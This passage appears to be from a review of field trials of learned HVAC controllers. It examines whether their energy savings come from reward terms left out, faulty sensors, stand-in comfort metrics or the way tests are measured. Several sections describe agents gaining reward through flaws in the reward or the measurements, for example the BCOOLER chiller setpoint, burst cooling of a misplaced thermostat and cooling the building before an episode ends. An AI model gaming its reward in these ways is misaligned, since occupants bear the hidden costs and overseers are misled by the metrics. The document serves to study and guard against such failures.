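The other comfort results depend on the choice of sensor. Mulayim and colleagues used the index that goes with the predicted mean vote to estimate the percentage of people likely to be dissatisfied. Based on the temperature in the return-air duct, which mixes air from the whole house, the average was 14% for the agent, 9% for an MPC controller they had tested two winters earlier, and 8% for the ordinary thermostat at a constant 21 °C. Based on the thermostat's own reading, the agent's average fell to 10%. The house was probably somewhat less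 comfortable under the agent than under the thermostat, which is unsurprising because it was also cooler.

Counting discomfort from the first few days is fair to the household but a little unfair to the agent when comparing it with MPC. Engineers often deliberately disturb a house to collect data for an MPC model, or adjust the controller by trial and error. Mulayim and colleagues point out that any discomfort this causes comes before the official test, so the results don't include it.

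### A year in Grenoble

Hosseini, Papadopoulos and colleagues (*Experimental insights on CIRLEM*) ran a learning controller called CIRLEM in six offices, a laboratory and a classroom of a university building in Grenoble, France, from April 2023 to March 2024. CIRLEM learns in the building itself, without a building model, so a faulty simulator cannot explain its behavior. Every 15 minutes it chose a temperature setpoint for each room and, in seven of the eight rooms, a carbon dioxide setpoint that controlled the ventilation.

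Its reward was a weighted sum of a comfort score and an energy score. The comfort score was 1 inside the comfort band and, for these rooms, 0.5 anywhere outside it. Each score usually had a weight of 50%. When the building's energy use rose above the 90th percentile of past use for the season, the weights changed to 85% for energy and 15% for comfort.

The published formula for the energy score is

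(E_now − E_before) / E_now

which is positive when energy use goes up. Taken literally, it rewards waste. This is probably a misprint, since energy use fell during the trial, and the calculations here assume the opposite sign.

With that correction, leaving the comfort band lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in normal conditions, and cutting energy use by one third within a step raises it by the same amount. Under the stress weights, leaving the band lowers the reward by only 0.075, which a cut of about 8% is enough to offset. Energy use is highest in very hot or very cold weather, so the reward favours a breach most when it would be most unpleasant. The comfort score also applies the same penalty to small and large breaches.

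The comfort record is unremarkable, even though this reward was on paper the most likely of any in these trials to cause discomfort. Hosseini and colleagues used sensors near people's desks to estimate how likely occupants were to be dissatisfied. In most months the estimate was similar to that for the same month before or after the trial. In September of both 2022 and 2023, for example, the median estimate was around 10%. Occupants' questionnaire responses followed a similar pattern. Conditions were worst mainly when the equipment was centrally switched off, as on weekends and during the August holiday.

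Several things outside the reward may have protected the occupants. The software that connected CIRLEM to the equipment limited the setpoints it could choose. Occupants could also change the setpoint on a screen in their room. CIRLEM overrode the change within 15 minutes, but it used the occupant's value as the starting point for its next choice. CIRLEM interacted with the building in only 59% of the time steps, because of software faults, communication errors and code revisions, and it was designed to take no action when energy use was low.

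The indoor temperature followed the outdoor temperature more closely during the trial than before it, as expected from a reward that treats every temperature inside the band as equally good. Hosseini and colleagues regard this as the intended flexibility. It is harder to tell whether the occupants minded, because they answered the questionnaires only in some months.

The sensor-based comfort estimate is not fully independent of the controller either. Partway through the project, the team replaced the comfort score in the reward with the same dissatisfaction index that it used to judge the results. An agent that learned to do well on that index would score well in the evaluation even if the index predicted these occupants' comfort poorly. The index comes from a comfort model for naturally ventilated buildings, but this building has mechanical heating and cooling. The questionnaires are therefore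 more valuable evidence, despite their gaps.

Energy use was 18% below the team's estimate of what the rooms would have used without CIRLEM. Most of the saving came from cooling, which used 32% less energy, while heating used 5% less.

### Oak Ridge and the earlier trials

*Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* reports the largest saving but gives the least information about comfort. It describes three field tests at a commercial building test facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, one each of a conventional controller, sequences from Guideline 36 (a published set of efficient control rules), and a reinforcement learning controller. Compared with the conventional controller, the guideline's rules cut hourly HVAC energy use by 45% and the learned controller cut it by 66%. The abstract gives neither the reward nor a comfort result, so we can't tell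 from the energy figures whether the learned controller saved energy only by running a wasteful system properly or partly by letting room temperatures become uncomfortable.

Comfort was already hard to measure in the first trials of deep reinforcement learning. In 2018, Zhang and Lam reported on an agent that controlled radiant heating in an office at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They trained it on a calibrated EnergyPlus model and ran it for three months. Heating demand fell by about 18% compared with the old rule-based controller, according to the summary by Silvestri and colleagues. Occupants could send feedback through a phone app, but few did.

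Gnu-RL, from 2019, was designed to avoid discomfort during early learning. The agent first learns to imitate the existing controller from its records, so that it starts with reasonable behaviour, and then improves through experience. Mulayim and colleagues planned to use it in the Indiana house but found it unworkable there. They deployed a modified version, whose setpoints were still low in the first days. Imitation gives the agent a safe start only to the extent that it models the house and copies the old controller accurately.

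At FLEXLAB, Touzani and colleagues (2021) gave an actor-critic agent control of a battery as well as the room setpoints. The battery makes comfort easier to maintain, because the agent can charge it when electricity is cheap without changing the room temperature.

In 2022, Svetozarevic and colleagues tested an agent that controlled the floor heating in a residential module in Dübendorf. Over five days, it cut energy use by 27%. A newer 30-day trial at the same site used ceiling heating panels and, according to Mulayim and colleagues, saved 26 to 32% without any loss of comfort. Hosseini and colleagues cite a school trial by Schmidt and colleagues that saved almost 33% with comfort similar to the reference period. These results make it unlikely that learned controllers save energy only by making people uncomfortable, although the comfort findings depend on how the researchers measured comfort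 and for how long.

### Comparing the breaches

| Trial | Time under learned control | Energy compared with baseline | Comfort | Likeliest cause of discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, Dübendorf, 2023 | 49 days, some excluded | 9% less cooling at first, somewhat more later | 68 to 69% fewer violations; about 0.5 °C too warm on hot evenings | Limited cooling power, and afternoon heat missing from the simulator |
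| Test cell, Berkeley, 2023 | 9 days | 16.8% less on mild days, almost no saving on hot days | Good on mild days; too warm on a hot day until the safety program acted | Poor learning or the simulator |
| House, Indiana, 2025 | 30 days, 23 of them analysed | 22% less | Three complaints; cooler than under the thermostat | Early learning for one complaint, the requested temperature for two |
| University rooms, Grenoble, 2023–24 | One year, active 59% of the time | 18% less than a modelled estimate | Similar to other years | Mostly equipment that was switched off |
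| Test building, Oak Ridge | Not in the abstract | 66% less | Not in the abstract | Unknown |

Only the first Indiana complaint clearly belongs to the learning period. The Dübendorf and Berkeley agents had finished training before they took over the equipment, so their breaches came from the policies the researchers meant to use. The Grenoble agent had no final policy, because it kept learning and the team changed its reward along the way. But exploration does not have to cause discomfort. BCOOLER, for example, explored only among actions that it predicted would stay within the managers' limits.

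The trials also show that the reward formula alone is not enough to predict occupants' comfort. The Grenoble reward gave only a very small penalty for leaving the comfort band, yet comfort barely changed. In Indiana, the agent missed the requested temperature for much of a day despite a very large penalty for doing so. Limits on the setpoints, spare heating or cooling capacity, and the quality of the training can all affect comfort more than the formula does.

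Failed connections are another complication. External faults interrupted the Indiana trial five times, for about a week in total. In Dübendorf, the building's default controller took over whenever the connection failed, and the team excluded days with more than about two and a half hours of interruption. Shorter interruptions could still leave the default controller's effects in the agent's comfort record. Failures can also mislead an agent that learns in the building. If it sends a 20 °C command that never reaches the thermostat, the records wrongly suggest that the command leaves the house cold. Mulayim and colleagues recommend checking that the thermostat has accepted each command before the agent learns from the result.

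### What would settle the question

A better trial would first need to be longer. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend at least seven days and ideally a month or more. That is a sensible minimum for estimating energy use, but complaints and extreme weather are rarer and take longer to measure. If complaints arrive independently, three in a month are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 a month. A second month in the Indiana house could easily have brought one complaint or seven with the same controller.

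Even a year of testing can include little extreme weather. The winter of the Grenoble trial averaged 6.1 °C, compared with 4.0 °C over the longer record. Fewer than 1% of its hours were colder than −3 °C, whereas 5% of winter hours normally are. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well the 15% weight on comfort would work in a severe cold spell. Researchers running season-long trials should report how much extreme weather occurred, and repeat the test in another year if there was hardly any.

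Researchers should also publish the reward at every step, with the comfort and energy terms listed separately. The log should include which controller was in charge and whether each command reached the equipment. Simulator training curves are common, but they only show the agent's performance in the simulator. A log from the real building would let anyone check whether the reward rose or fell during a comfort breach.

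Comfort has to be measured independently of the reward. Sensors at people's desks, like those in Grenoble, would help if the agent isn't trained on their readings. Short questionnaires to randomly chosen occupants would help more.

With these records, most breaches would be fairly easy to diagnose. Suppose occupants report that an office is cold on winter mornings. If the agent's reward on those mornings is higher than the old controller would have earned in the same weather, the reward function favours the cold office and the owner should change it. If the agent's reward is lower, the agent is performing poorly even by that reward function, and the researchers can replay the same mornings in the simulator. If the simulated office is cold too, the agent needs more or better training. If it is warm, the simulator needs correcting first.

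## Do energy savings come from what the reward leaves out?

Most HVAC rewards include no term for damp air, stale air, compressor wear or bacteria in hot-water tanks. Temperature readings reveal when a controller saves energy by letting a room get cold, but they don't reveal these other problems. A controller could therefore do well on both energy and temperature while saving energy in ways that cause harm later.

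One way to check whether a saving comes from an omission is to add the omitted factor to the objective, which should then shrink the saving. In a simulation that added humidity, the saving grew slightly. Simulated hot-water controllers have also saved a good deal of energy with hygiene in their objective. There is little evidence either way from real buildings. The best-documented distortion in field results comes from where and for how long researchers measure the energy.

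### Damp air as free cooling

*MPC for Energy Efficient HVAC Control with Humidity and Latent Heat Considerations* (Raman, Devaprasad and colleagues, 2019) compares three controllers in simulations of the University of Florida auditorium on one hot, one mild and one cold day. The rule-based controller always cooled the supply air to 12.8 °C, which also dried it. The two MPC controllers minimised energy use within comfort limits, but only one had a humidity limit and a model of the moisture that the cooling coil removes.

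On damp nights, the temperature-only controller drew in outdoor air because it was slightly cooler than the indoor air. The indoor humidity then stayed above its limit for hours. The outdoor air also took more energy to cool, because water vapour releases heat when it condenses on the coil. For example, the coil has to remove about 80% more heat to cool outdoor air at 22 °C and 90% relative humidity to 12.8 °C than to cool indoor air at 24 °C and 54% to the same temperature.

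Both MPC controllers used less energy than rule-based control, but the temperature-only one used about 5% more than the humidity-aware one. Leaving out humidity made the air worse and saved no energy compared with including it.

A daytime test might have missed the problem. On the hot day, the temperature-only controller had to supply very cold air to remove the heat from a full auditorium, which also kept the room dry. Raman and colleagues warn that damp nights repeated over a season could cause mould, and that experiments shorter than a few months may not reveal the harm. Their warning about mould is a prediction, since each simulation covered only 24 hours.

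Leaving out humidity had a different effect in a field test in an occupied Indiana house. Pergantis, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning*, ran MPC for 38 summer days, with one model that held humidity constant and another that predicted it. Both models led to similar cost savings. But when the controller also had to keep the air conditioner's power below a limit from 4 to 8 pm, the constant-humidity version broke the limit far more often and by more. The records from all 38 days suggest only about two hours of mild discomfort, so leaving out humidity mainly made the controller worse at keeping to the power limit promised to the electricity company.

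Earlier field trials provide little evidence about humidity. Only three of the 25 experiments that Pergantis and colleagues counted in previous reviews accounted for the energy needed to remove moisture, and none of the three was in a home. Sometimes the sensors are missing, as in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, which penalises only temperature because its testbed cannot measure humidity or air speed.

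### Fresh air

In a survey cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, occupants of two Norwegian buildings rated the importance of poor air quality to their comfort at 9 out of 10 and that of uncomfortable temperature at 8. Heating or cooling outdoor air takes energy, so an agent rewarded for saving energy can earn more reward by ventilating less, unless the reward penalizes this or a limit prevents it.

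The simulated agent in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) can set the ventilation intensity anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, and its reward includes only energy and temperature. In a room with constant occupancy, carbon dioxide's excess over the outdoor level is inversely proportional to the flow of fresh air. If the outdoor level is 420 parts per million and a setting of 0.5 keeps a room at 900, lowering the setting to 0.3 raises the room's level to 420 + 480 × 0.5/0.3 = 1,220. The reward would include the energy saved but not the staler air, so only the lower bound of 0.3 protects the occupants.

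In *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026), the simulated fan delivers the airflow the agent requests or the airflow needed to keep carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million, whichever is larger. The reward includes only the squared temperature error, so the agent gains nothing by saving fan energy. The carbon dioxide limit would become important if an engineer added an energy term to the reward.

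A controller could save energy by supplying too little fresh air, but this remains only a possibility. The Berkeley agent lowered carbon dioxide by cooling with outdoor air. In very hot or cold weather, however, the same reward would favour closing the outdoor-air damper.

### Wear and upkeep

A controller that responds to every change in price or temperature may switch equipment on and off more often. Suppose a compressor costs €2,000 to replace and lasts for 100,000 starts. Each start then costs €0.02, and four extra starts an hour cost €0.08, as much as keeping the earlier example room four degrees warmer. If the reward includes only energy and comfort, the agent will make those extra starts even when they save much less than €0.08.

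Khabbazi and colleagues found that several papers on reinforcement learning field trials used reward functions that favour smooth actions. They don't identify a trial in which a learned controller saved energy by wearing out equipment. Such a trial would be hard to recognise, since a compressor that will fail after eight years instead of fifteen appears to work normally in a month-long test.

Labour is a larger cost, at least for research systems. Khabbazi and colleagues report that deploying MPC in one house took 190 engineer-days, 40 of which would recur in every new house. Pergantis and colleagues estimate that their controller saves about $419 a year on heating and cooling. At $400 a day, those 40 days would cost $16,000, or about 38 years of savings. A company would presumably get much faster with practice. The agent doesn't control this cost, so no reward could reduce it, but the owner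 has to subtract it from the savings.

### Cooler water and Legionella

Legionella control in hot-water tanks is the clearest case in which a learned controller saved energy by reducing something its reward did not protect. Legionella bacteria grow in lukewarm water and can cause severe pneumonia when people breathe in droplets, for example in a shower. Keeping the tank hot prevents growth but wastes energy.

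Kazmi, Mehmood and colleagues (2018), in *Gigawatt-hour Scale Savings on a Budget of Zero*, tested hot-water control in 32 Dutch houses, 19 with a learning agent and 13 with a conventional rule. The agent decided when a heat pump should reheat a 200-litre tank. Its reward had a very large penalty for delivering water below 45 °C, a term for energy, and a bonus for learning about the system, but no term for hygiene.

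The conventional rule reheated the tank when the water in the middle fell to 47.5 °C. The agent waited longer and sometimes let it fall to almost 40 °C. In a comparison of ten houses with similar water use, the agent's houses used about 20% less energy. In the five houses with extra sensors at the tank's outlet, the water there never fell below 45 °C, so comfort did not suffer.

The lower temperature saved energy because a cooler tank loses less heat, but it also made the tank more suitable for Legionella. Kazmi and colleagues had anticipated this risk, so a separate cycle, deliberately kept out of the agent's control, heated the tank to 65 °C every two weeks. The sensors in the houses did not measure bacteria, only temperature, flow and energy, so the trial could not show whether this cycle fully offset the risk from cooler water.

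In *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters*, Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) included hygiene in the objective of an MPC controller. They tested the controller in an occupied house, using a heat pump without its backup heating element. The objective penalized average tank temperatures below 48.8 °C. The penalty for each degree-hour below that level was ten times the highest price of a kilowatt-hour over the next day.

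With this penalty, the controller overheated the tank to keep the average temperature up during long showers. Reyes Premer and colleagues therefore turned the penalty off during medium and large draws and for a time afterwards, and the controller performed better. This is reasonable because the risk they cite depends on the long-term average, which a short drop barely changes. A tank at 51 °C for 22 hours and 35 °C for two hours averages 49.7 °C. But three people showering at different times could turn the penalty off for much of the day, so a penalty on the daily average would match the risk more closely. Even with the hygiene term, the controller cut energy costs by 23 to 28% compared with a standard heater that used its backup element.

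Simulations also suggest that learning agents can still save energy when they must meet a hygiene requirement. *Reinforcement learning for occupant-centric operation of residential energy system* describes its model of Legionella growth as the first in a reinforcement learning controller. Heidari, Maréchal and Khovalyg (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for proactive operation of residential energy systems*, used weather and hot-water records from three Swiss sites and report savings of 7 to 60% without harm to comfort or health. Most of the saving came from using solar power at the right times. In *An occupant-centric control framework for balancing comfort, energy use and hygiene* (2022), the same researchers report a 23.8% saving with hygiene maintained. These results are only as reliable as the model of bacterial growth, and water samples from real houses would be better evidence.

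### Server fans and power usage effectiveness

Data centres have a standard efficiency measure called power usage effectiveness (PUE), which *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) defines as

PUE = total facility energy / energy used by the computing equipment

A lower power usage effectiveness (PUE) is better, and a PUE of 1 would mean that cooling and other overheads used no energy. A cooling agent can lower PUE by reducing the energy used for cooling, but also by making the computing equipment use more energy, so PUE is a less suitable reward than it looks.

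The fans inside air-cooled servers make this possible because their energy normally counts as computing energy, even though they cool the servers. The fans speed up when the room gets warmer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) notes that researchers often model fan power as the cube of fan speed. Under that model, a 30% increase in speed multiplies the power by 1.3³, or about 2.2.

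Suppose the computing equipment draws 1,000 kW, including 50 kW for server fans, and everything else draws 300 kW. The PUE is 1,300 / 1,000 = 1.30. An agent raises the air temperature, which saves 40 kW of cooling but makes the server fans run 30% faster, so they draw 110 kW. The facility now uses 1,060 + 260 = 1,320 kW. Its PUE has improved to 1.25 even though it uses 20 kW more.

This example shows that the problem is possible, not that an agent has caused it in a real data centre. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* reports a related effect in one liquid-cooled server, whose measured power rose by about 0.28% for each degree the coolant warmed. These measurements don't cover fan energy in air-cooled servers. But if warming the coolant by 10 °C adds 28 kW to a 1,000 kW computing load and the overhead stays at 300 kW, PUE falls from 1.30 to 1.29 while the electricity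 bill rises.

PUE also penalises some real savings. *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) points out that PUE gets worse when operators save computing energy without reducing cooling. In the original example, switching off 100 kW of idle servers raises PUE from 1.30 to 1.33. A reward based on total facility energy for the same computing work avoids both errors.

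### Stand-ins for comfort

A reward can also include comfort but measure something else in its place. Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, trained an agent to choose the temperature of the air supplied to a large university building. Separate units in the rooms then heated or cooled the air further. The agent's comfort score was

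1 / (Δ + 1) if Δ is at most 10 °F, and −Δ otherwise

where Δ is the gap between the supply-air setpoint and the average temperature that the occupants had requested. If they wanted 72 °F (22 °C), the agent got the full score of 1 for supplying air at 72 °F, whether the rooms were at 68 or 80 °F. Air at 72 °F can't hold a classroom full of people at 72 °F on its own, because it has to be cooler than the room to carry their heat away. The room units may have kept people comfortable, but the score would have been the same if those units had failed.

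Naug and colleagues also used the gap between these two temperatures to judge comfort when they evaluated the agent, so the evaluation could not reveal a problem with the stand-in. They tested the agent on models fitted to the building's records. Over 31 weeks of data, a version retrained every week used about 13% less cooling energy and 7% less heating energy than the old rules, but it is unknown whether the rooms would have been equally comfortable.

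Their energy measure was much better, because it included the room units as well as the central equipment. A version of the agent without weekly retraining supplied air that was too cold in cool weather, so the room units had to heat it. Heating energy rose by 55%, which a meter on the central equipment alone might not have recorded. The building had no indoor humidity sensors, but a fixed rule dried damp outdoor air before the agent chose how far to reheat it. The agent therefore couldn't save energy by skipping the drying.

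*HVAC control based on reinforcement learning and fuzzy reasoning* (Yao, Huang and Teo, 2025) used a comfort measure closer to what people feel. The agent's reward combines electricity cost with the predicted mean vote (PMV), which includes air speed. In simulation, the agent learned to keep PMV the same by blowing air faster and cooling the room less. It saved 6.16% more in energy costs than agents that controlled only the supply temperature, and its comfort score was 15.15% better.

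In a warm room, this is probably good control. Moving air cools people, and ASHRAE Standard 55 allows higher air speeds in warm rooms than in cool ones. But PMV describes the body as a whole, so it doesn't capture draughts, which are unwanted cooling of one part of the body, such as the neck. Yao and colleagues also calculate the air speed from the airflow and the properties of the system, and a person directly under an air outlet may feel a much stronger draught than the calculation suggests. If that draught is uncomfortable, part of the energy saving came from discomfort that the reward left out. The simulation can't show whether this happens, but measuring the air speed at each desk and asking the occupants could.

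### Heat from the room next door

Even when a reward includes every relevant cost, researchers can overestimate the energy saving by measuring only part of the building. Khabbazi and colleagues compared field tests that controlled a whole commercial building with tests that controlled only part of one. The average energy saving, with longer tests given more weight, was 13% in 26 whole-building tests and 27% in 40 part-building tests. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.004).

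They conjecture that the controlled rooms take heat from their neighbours. Suppose the example room, which loses 200 W to the outdoors for every degree of difference, also exchanges 100 W per degree with the room next door. It is 5 °C outside and both rooms are normally at 21 °C. The controller lets its own room cool to 18 °C:

| | Both rooms at 21 °C | Controlled room at 18 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Heat lost outdoors from the controlled room | 3,200 W | 2,600 W |
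| Heat received from next door | 0 W | 300 W |
| Heat supplied by the controlled room's heater | 3,200 W | 2,300 W |
| Extra heat supplied next door | 0 W | 300 W |

The controlled room's metered power fell by 900 W, or 28%, but the neighbour's heater used 300 W more, which offset a third of that saving. The two rooms together saved only 600 W, or 19% of what the controlled room used before. An agent whose reward counts only its own room's energy would learn to exploit the neighbour's heater in the same way.

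The 14-point gap could also have other causes. Researchers who control only a few rooms may choose the ones that waste the most energy, and can give each room more attention. The comparison included tests shorter than a week, which tend to show larger savings. In homes, where rooms also exchange heat, savings were similar, at 25% for part of a building and 23% for the whole.

### Heat from the walls

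A short test can also count heat already stored in the building as an energy saving. If a controller lets the rooms run cooler, the walls and floors release stored heat into them. When the test ends and the old controller returns the rooms to their usual temperature, it has to reheat the structure, but nobody counts that energy against the new controller. Khabbazi and colleagues suggest, again as a conjecture, that this is why shorter tests show larger savings.

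In homes, energy savings averaged 57% in four tests shorter than a week and 22% in 16 longer ones. Khabbazi and colleagues call these figures cost savings in the text of their review, but their chart labels them as energy savings and shows cost savings of 42% and 16%. In commercial buildings, energy savings averaged 41% in four short tests and 15% in 24 longer ones. The review includes no significance test of these differences because there were so few short tests.

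A rough calculation suggests that stored heat explains only part of the difference between savings of 57% and 22%. Suppose a house's structure stores 10 kWh of heat per degree, and its heat pump delivers 3 kWh of heat per kWh of electricity and normally uses 20 kWh of electricity a day. If the structure ends a test 2 °C colder than it started, it has released 20 kWh of heat, which the heat pump would have needed 6.7 kWh of electricity to supply. That adds 11 percentage points to the saving in a three-day test, but only about 1 point in a 30-day test. To add the full 35 points in three days, the structure would have to cool by more than 6 °C, which occupants would notice. Small samples, unusual weather and a preference for publishing impressive results probably contribute too.

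Most of these tests used MPC, so the gaps come from how researchers measure savings, not from one type of algorithm. But a learning agent can learn to exploit a measurement error. If every training episode ends at midnight and the reward ignores the temperature of the walls at that moment, the policy with the highest reward lets the building cool before midnight. In a real building, warming it up again the next morning adds to the heating bill.

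Khabbazi and colleagues excluded weaker tests, keeping only those that lasted at least a week, covered a whole building or a large part of one, and used measurements from a real building as the baseline. Energy savings in the remaining tests still averaged 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings. These criteria make the evidence for energy savings stronger, but they don't cover damp, stale air, wear or bacteria.

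### Measurements that would settle whether a saving is real

| Possible source of the saving | Evidence so far | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Damp air | Harm shown in simulation, with no energy gained | Indoor humidity day and night through a damp season |
| Less fresh air | Only possible | Outdoor airflow, and carbon dioxide where people sit |
| Equipment wear | Only possible | Compressor starts, running hours and several years of repairs |
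| Cooler hot water | Observed in a trial; effect on Legionella unknown | Temperatures at several heights in the tank, and water samples |
| Faster server fans | Only possible | Total facility energy for the same computing work, with server fans metered separately |
| A poor stand-in for comfort | Used in simulation; harm only possible | Room temperature and air speed at desks, and occupants' own ratings |
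| Heat from neighbouring rooms | Larger savings observed in part-building tests; cause conjectured | Heating and cooling energy in the neighbouring rooms |
| Heat from the structure | Larger savings observed in short tests; cause conjectured | Wall and floor temperatures at the start and end |

Khabbazi and colleagues recommend measuring the old controller's energy use in the same building, or in a similar one nearby, because savings tend to look larger against a simulated baseline. In commercial buildings, savings averaged 23% against simulated baselines and 17% against measured ones. The old and new controllers could alternate in blocks of several weeks, so that both run in a range of weather. After each block, the researchers would either wait for the building's structure to return to its starting temperature and count the energy this takes, or correct for the stored heat. They should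 also give a confidence interval for the saving, which only 9% of the reviewed papers do.

If one of the other measurements gets worse under the learned controller, the researchers can add a penalty for it to the reward or set a limit on it, retrain the agent and repeat the trial. Any part of the energy saving that then consistently disappears probably came from leaving that measurement out of the reward.

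## Do controllers exploit faulty sensors and simulators?

Errors in sensors and simulators change what learned controllers do, sometimes greatly. But there are very few documented cases in which a controller gained reward from such an error while the building performed worse, and the clearest one comes from a simulated building. In most of the other cases, bad data simply caused the controller to act poorly.

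An error in a sensor or simulator misleads an agent if it worsens the agent's decisions without making any bad action more rewarding. The agent exploits the error if a bad action scores better than a good one because of it, so that training steers the agent towards the bad action. In that case, more training can make the behaviour worse.

### BCOOLER's 47 °F setpoint

The most instructive case from a real building is BCOOLER, the learning controller that ran two chiller plants within limits agreed with their managers. One limit required the plant's chilled water to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) at a master sensor, but each chiller used its own sensor to reach its setpoint. Luo and colleagues report that one chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the master sensor, so a setpoint of 45 °F gave a master reading of only 43 °F. Because warmer water takes less energy to produce, BCOOLER learned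 to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45 °F.

The paper lists this among the improvements that BCOOLER discovered. Whether it was one depends on which sensor was wrong:

| | Master sensor is right, chiller's sensor reads 2 °F high | Chiller's sensor is right, master sensor reads 2 °F low |
|---|---|---|
| Actual water temperature at a 45 °F setpoint | 43 °F | 45 °F |
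| Actual water temperature at a 47 °F setpoint | 45 °F | 47 °F |
| Master reading at a 47 °F setpoint | 45 °F | 45 °F |
| Effect of the higher setpoint | Stops wasteful overcooling | Exceeds the real limit by 2 °F |

BCOOLER's reward and constraints cannot distinguish an accurate master sensor from one with a steady error. The reward counts only energy, which falls as the setpoint rises in both cases. The constraint compares the master reading with 45 °F, and the reading is 45 °F in both cases. BCOOLER's neural networks predict what the master sensor will read, so their predictions can match the reading even when the reading is wrong. The safety margin doesn't help either, because it depends on how much the networks' predictions differ, and the networks would all learn the same error.

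Other evidence suggests that BCOOLER really did correct an error. Luo and colleagues compared the two readings when only one chiller was running, so both sensors measured the same water. In one of their plots, the relationship between the readings changed abruptly when somebody recalibrated the chillers' sensors, which suggests that those sensors had drifted. The sensors' positions probably don't explain the gap, since water usually warms slightly on its way from the chiller, which would make the master sensor read higher, not lower. But the paper doesn't report checking the master sensor against an independent thermometer.

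A conventional control loop could have done the same thing by raising the chiller's setpoint until the master sensor read 45 °F. An energy-saving agent is a concern because it removes spare margin wherever the readings stay within limits. At a setpoint of 45 °F, this plant had 2 °F of unrequested margin. If a sensor is equally likely to read high or low, and an agent keeps its reading exactly at the limit, the real temperature will exceed the limit about half the time. A manager who knows that the sensor is accurate to within 1 °F could avoid this by setting the limit to 44 °F.

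### Drift, jumps and stuck readings

Recalibrating a sensor can also make a controller's predictions wrong. BCOOLER's networks trained on all the data collected so far, which grew by about 10,000 examples a month, or about 300 a day. If the sensors were recalibrated after a month with a 2 °F gap between them, a large majority of the examples would come from before the change. The networks would keep predicting that a 47 °F setpoint gives a master reading of 45 °F, when it now gives 47 °F.

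The master reading would jump by 2 °F whether the technician had corrected the chiller's sensor or the master sensor. In the first case the water has only just become too warm, and in the second it had been too warm all along. The maintenance log would show which sensor was corrected, but BCOOLER did not use the log.

Luo and colleagues also found missing data, physically implausible values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors that reported in different units from the constraints. The last two faults can disable a limit completely. A sensor stuck at 44 °F satisfies an upper limit of 45 °F whatever the agent does, and networks trained on its readings would confidently predict 44 °F for every action. If a sensor reports in Celsius but the limit of 45 is in Fahrenheit, water at 30 °C passes. An agent that minimises energy would then make the water as warm as its other limits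 allow.

The team repaired some of this data, dropped the rest from training, and made a checklist that sped up the work at the second site. Automatic checks caught many faults during operation. The team found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or by noticing that the plant had already switched back to its old controller.

Sensor faults are also common outside these two plants. *IOGRUCloud* (2026) describes a climate-control platform for indoor farms, with thousands of sensors at more than 30 sites. Sensor drift degraded control there more than any weakness in the control algorithm did. After the first year, the developers added redundant sensors and used the median of their readings. If three sensors in one place read 22.0, 22.1 and 24.0 °C, for example, the median is 22.1 °C, so the drifting sensor has almost no effect.

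Ali and colleagues built a hotel system with a temperature forecaster that learns continuously and five checks that limit how much a corrupt reading can change it. In a replay of past data, the forecasts recovered from three sudden spikes of 3 to 5 °C within one to nine five-minute cycles. Slow drift is harder to stop with these checks, because a sensor that drifts by 0.01 °C per cycle stays within the plausible range for days, and the forecaster learns a little of the error each cycle.

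### Sensor placement

A well-calibrated sensor can still be in the wrong place. In the Indiana house, the thermostat and a sensor in the return-air duct gave different estimates of discomfort. Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings*, warn that assumptions about sensor placement "can quickly come undone" in a physical building, though they did not test this.

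An agent can exploit a badly placed sensor when the sensor's error depends on the agent's actions. Suppose a thermostat hangs in the path of an air outlet, so that a strong stream of cold air lowers its reading to 24 °C while the desks are still at 26 °C. An agent that controls the fan could learn to satisfy the comfort term with short bursts of cold air, which use less energy than cooling the room. Researchers don't seem to have caught an agent doing this in any published HVAC trial, but they could not catch it if they measured comfort with the agent's own thermostat.

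### Controllers given false readings

In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021), Xu, Fu and colleagues tested what happens when a learned controller receives bad temperature readings. They simulated a four-zone building in California in August. At each one-minute step, a fault could replace the reading with a random value between 10 and 40 °C. They compared an ordinary deep Q-network with a fault-tolerant version, which has two extra neural networks. One predicts the current temperature from the previous 20 minutes. The other chooses whether to pass this prediction or the sensor's reading to the agent.

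| Chance of a false reading | Ordinary agent: time outside the comfort band | Ordinary agent: energy cost | Fault-tolerant agent: time outside the comfort band | Fault-tolerant agent: energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 258 | 0.1% | 258 |
| 40% | 19.1% | 206 | 1.0% | 298 |
| 80% | 34.4% | 185 | 5.9% | 317 |

When 80% of the readings were false, the ordinary agent's energy cost fell by 28%, but the rooms were uncomfortable for a third of the time, averaged over the four zones. An owner who looked only at the energy bill might think the agent had become more efficient.

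But the false readings misled the agent. About 85% of the values between 10 and 40 °C lie outside the comfort band of 20 to 24.4 °C, so a reward calculated from the false readings would have been very poor. Xu and colleagues also describe adding faults to the training data of the two extra networks but not to the agent's, so the agent apparently had no chance to learn to exploit them.

The fault-tolerant version clearly works against wildly wrong readings, although cooling the rooms properly costs more. It would probably help much less with a gap like BCOOLER's, because the faults in these tests lasted at most a few minutes. If a sensor always reads 1 °C low, the predictor learns from readings that are also 1 °C low, so its prediction matches the faulty reading. Yet Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that bias, drift and similar sensor faults make up more than 25% of all faults in terminal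 boxes.

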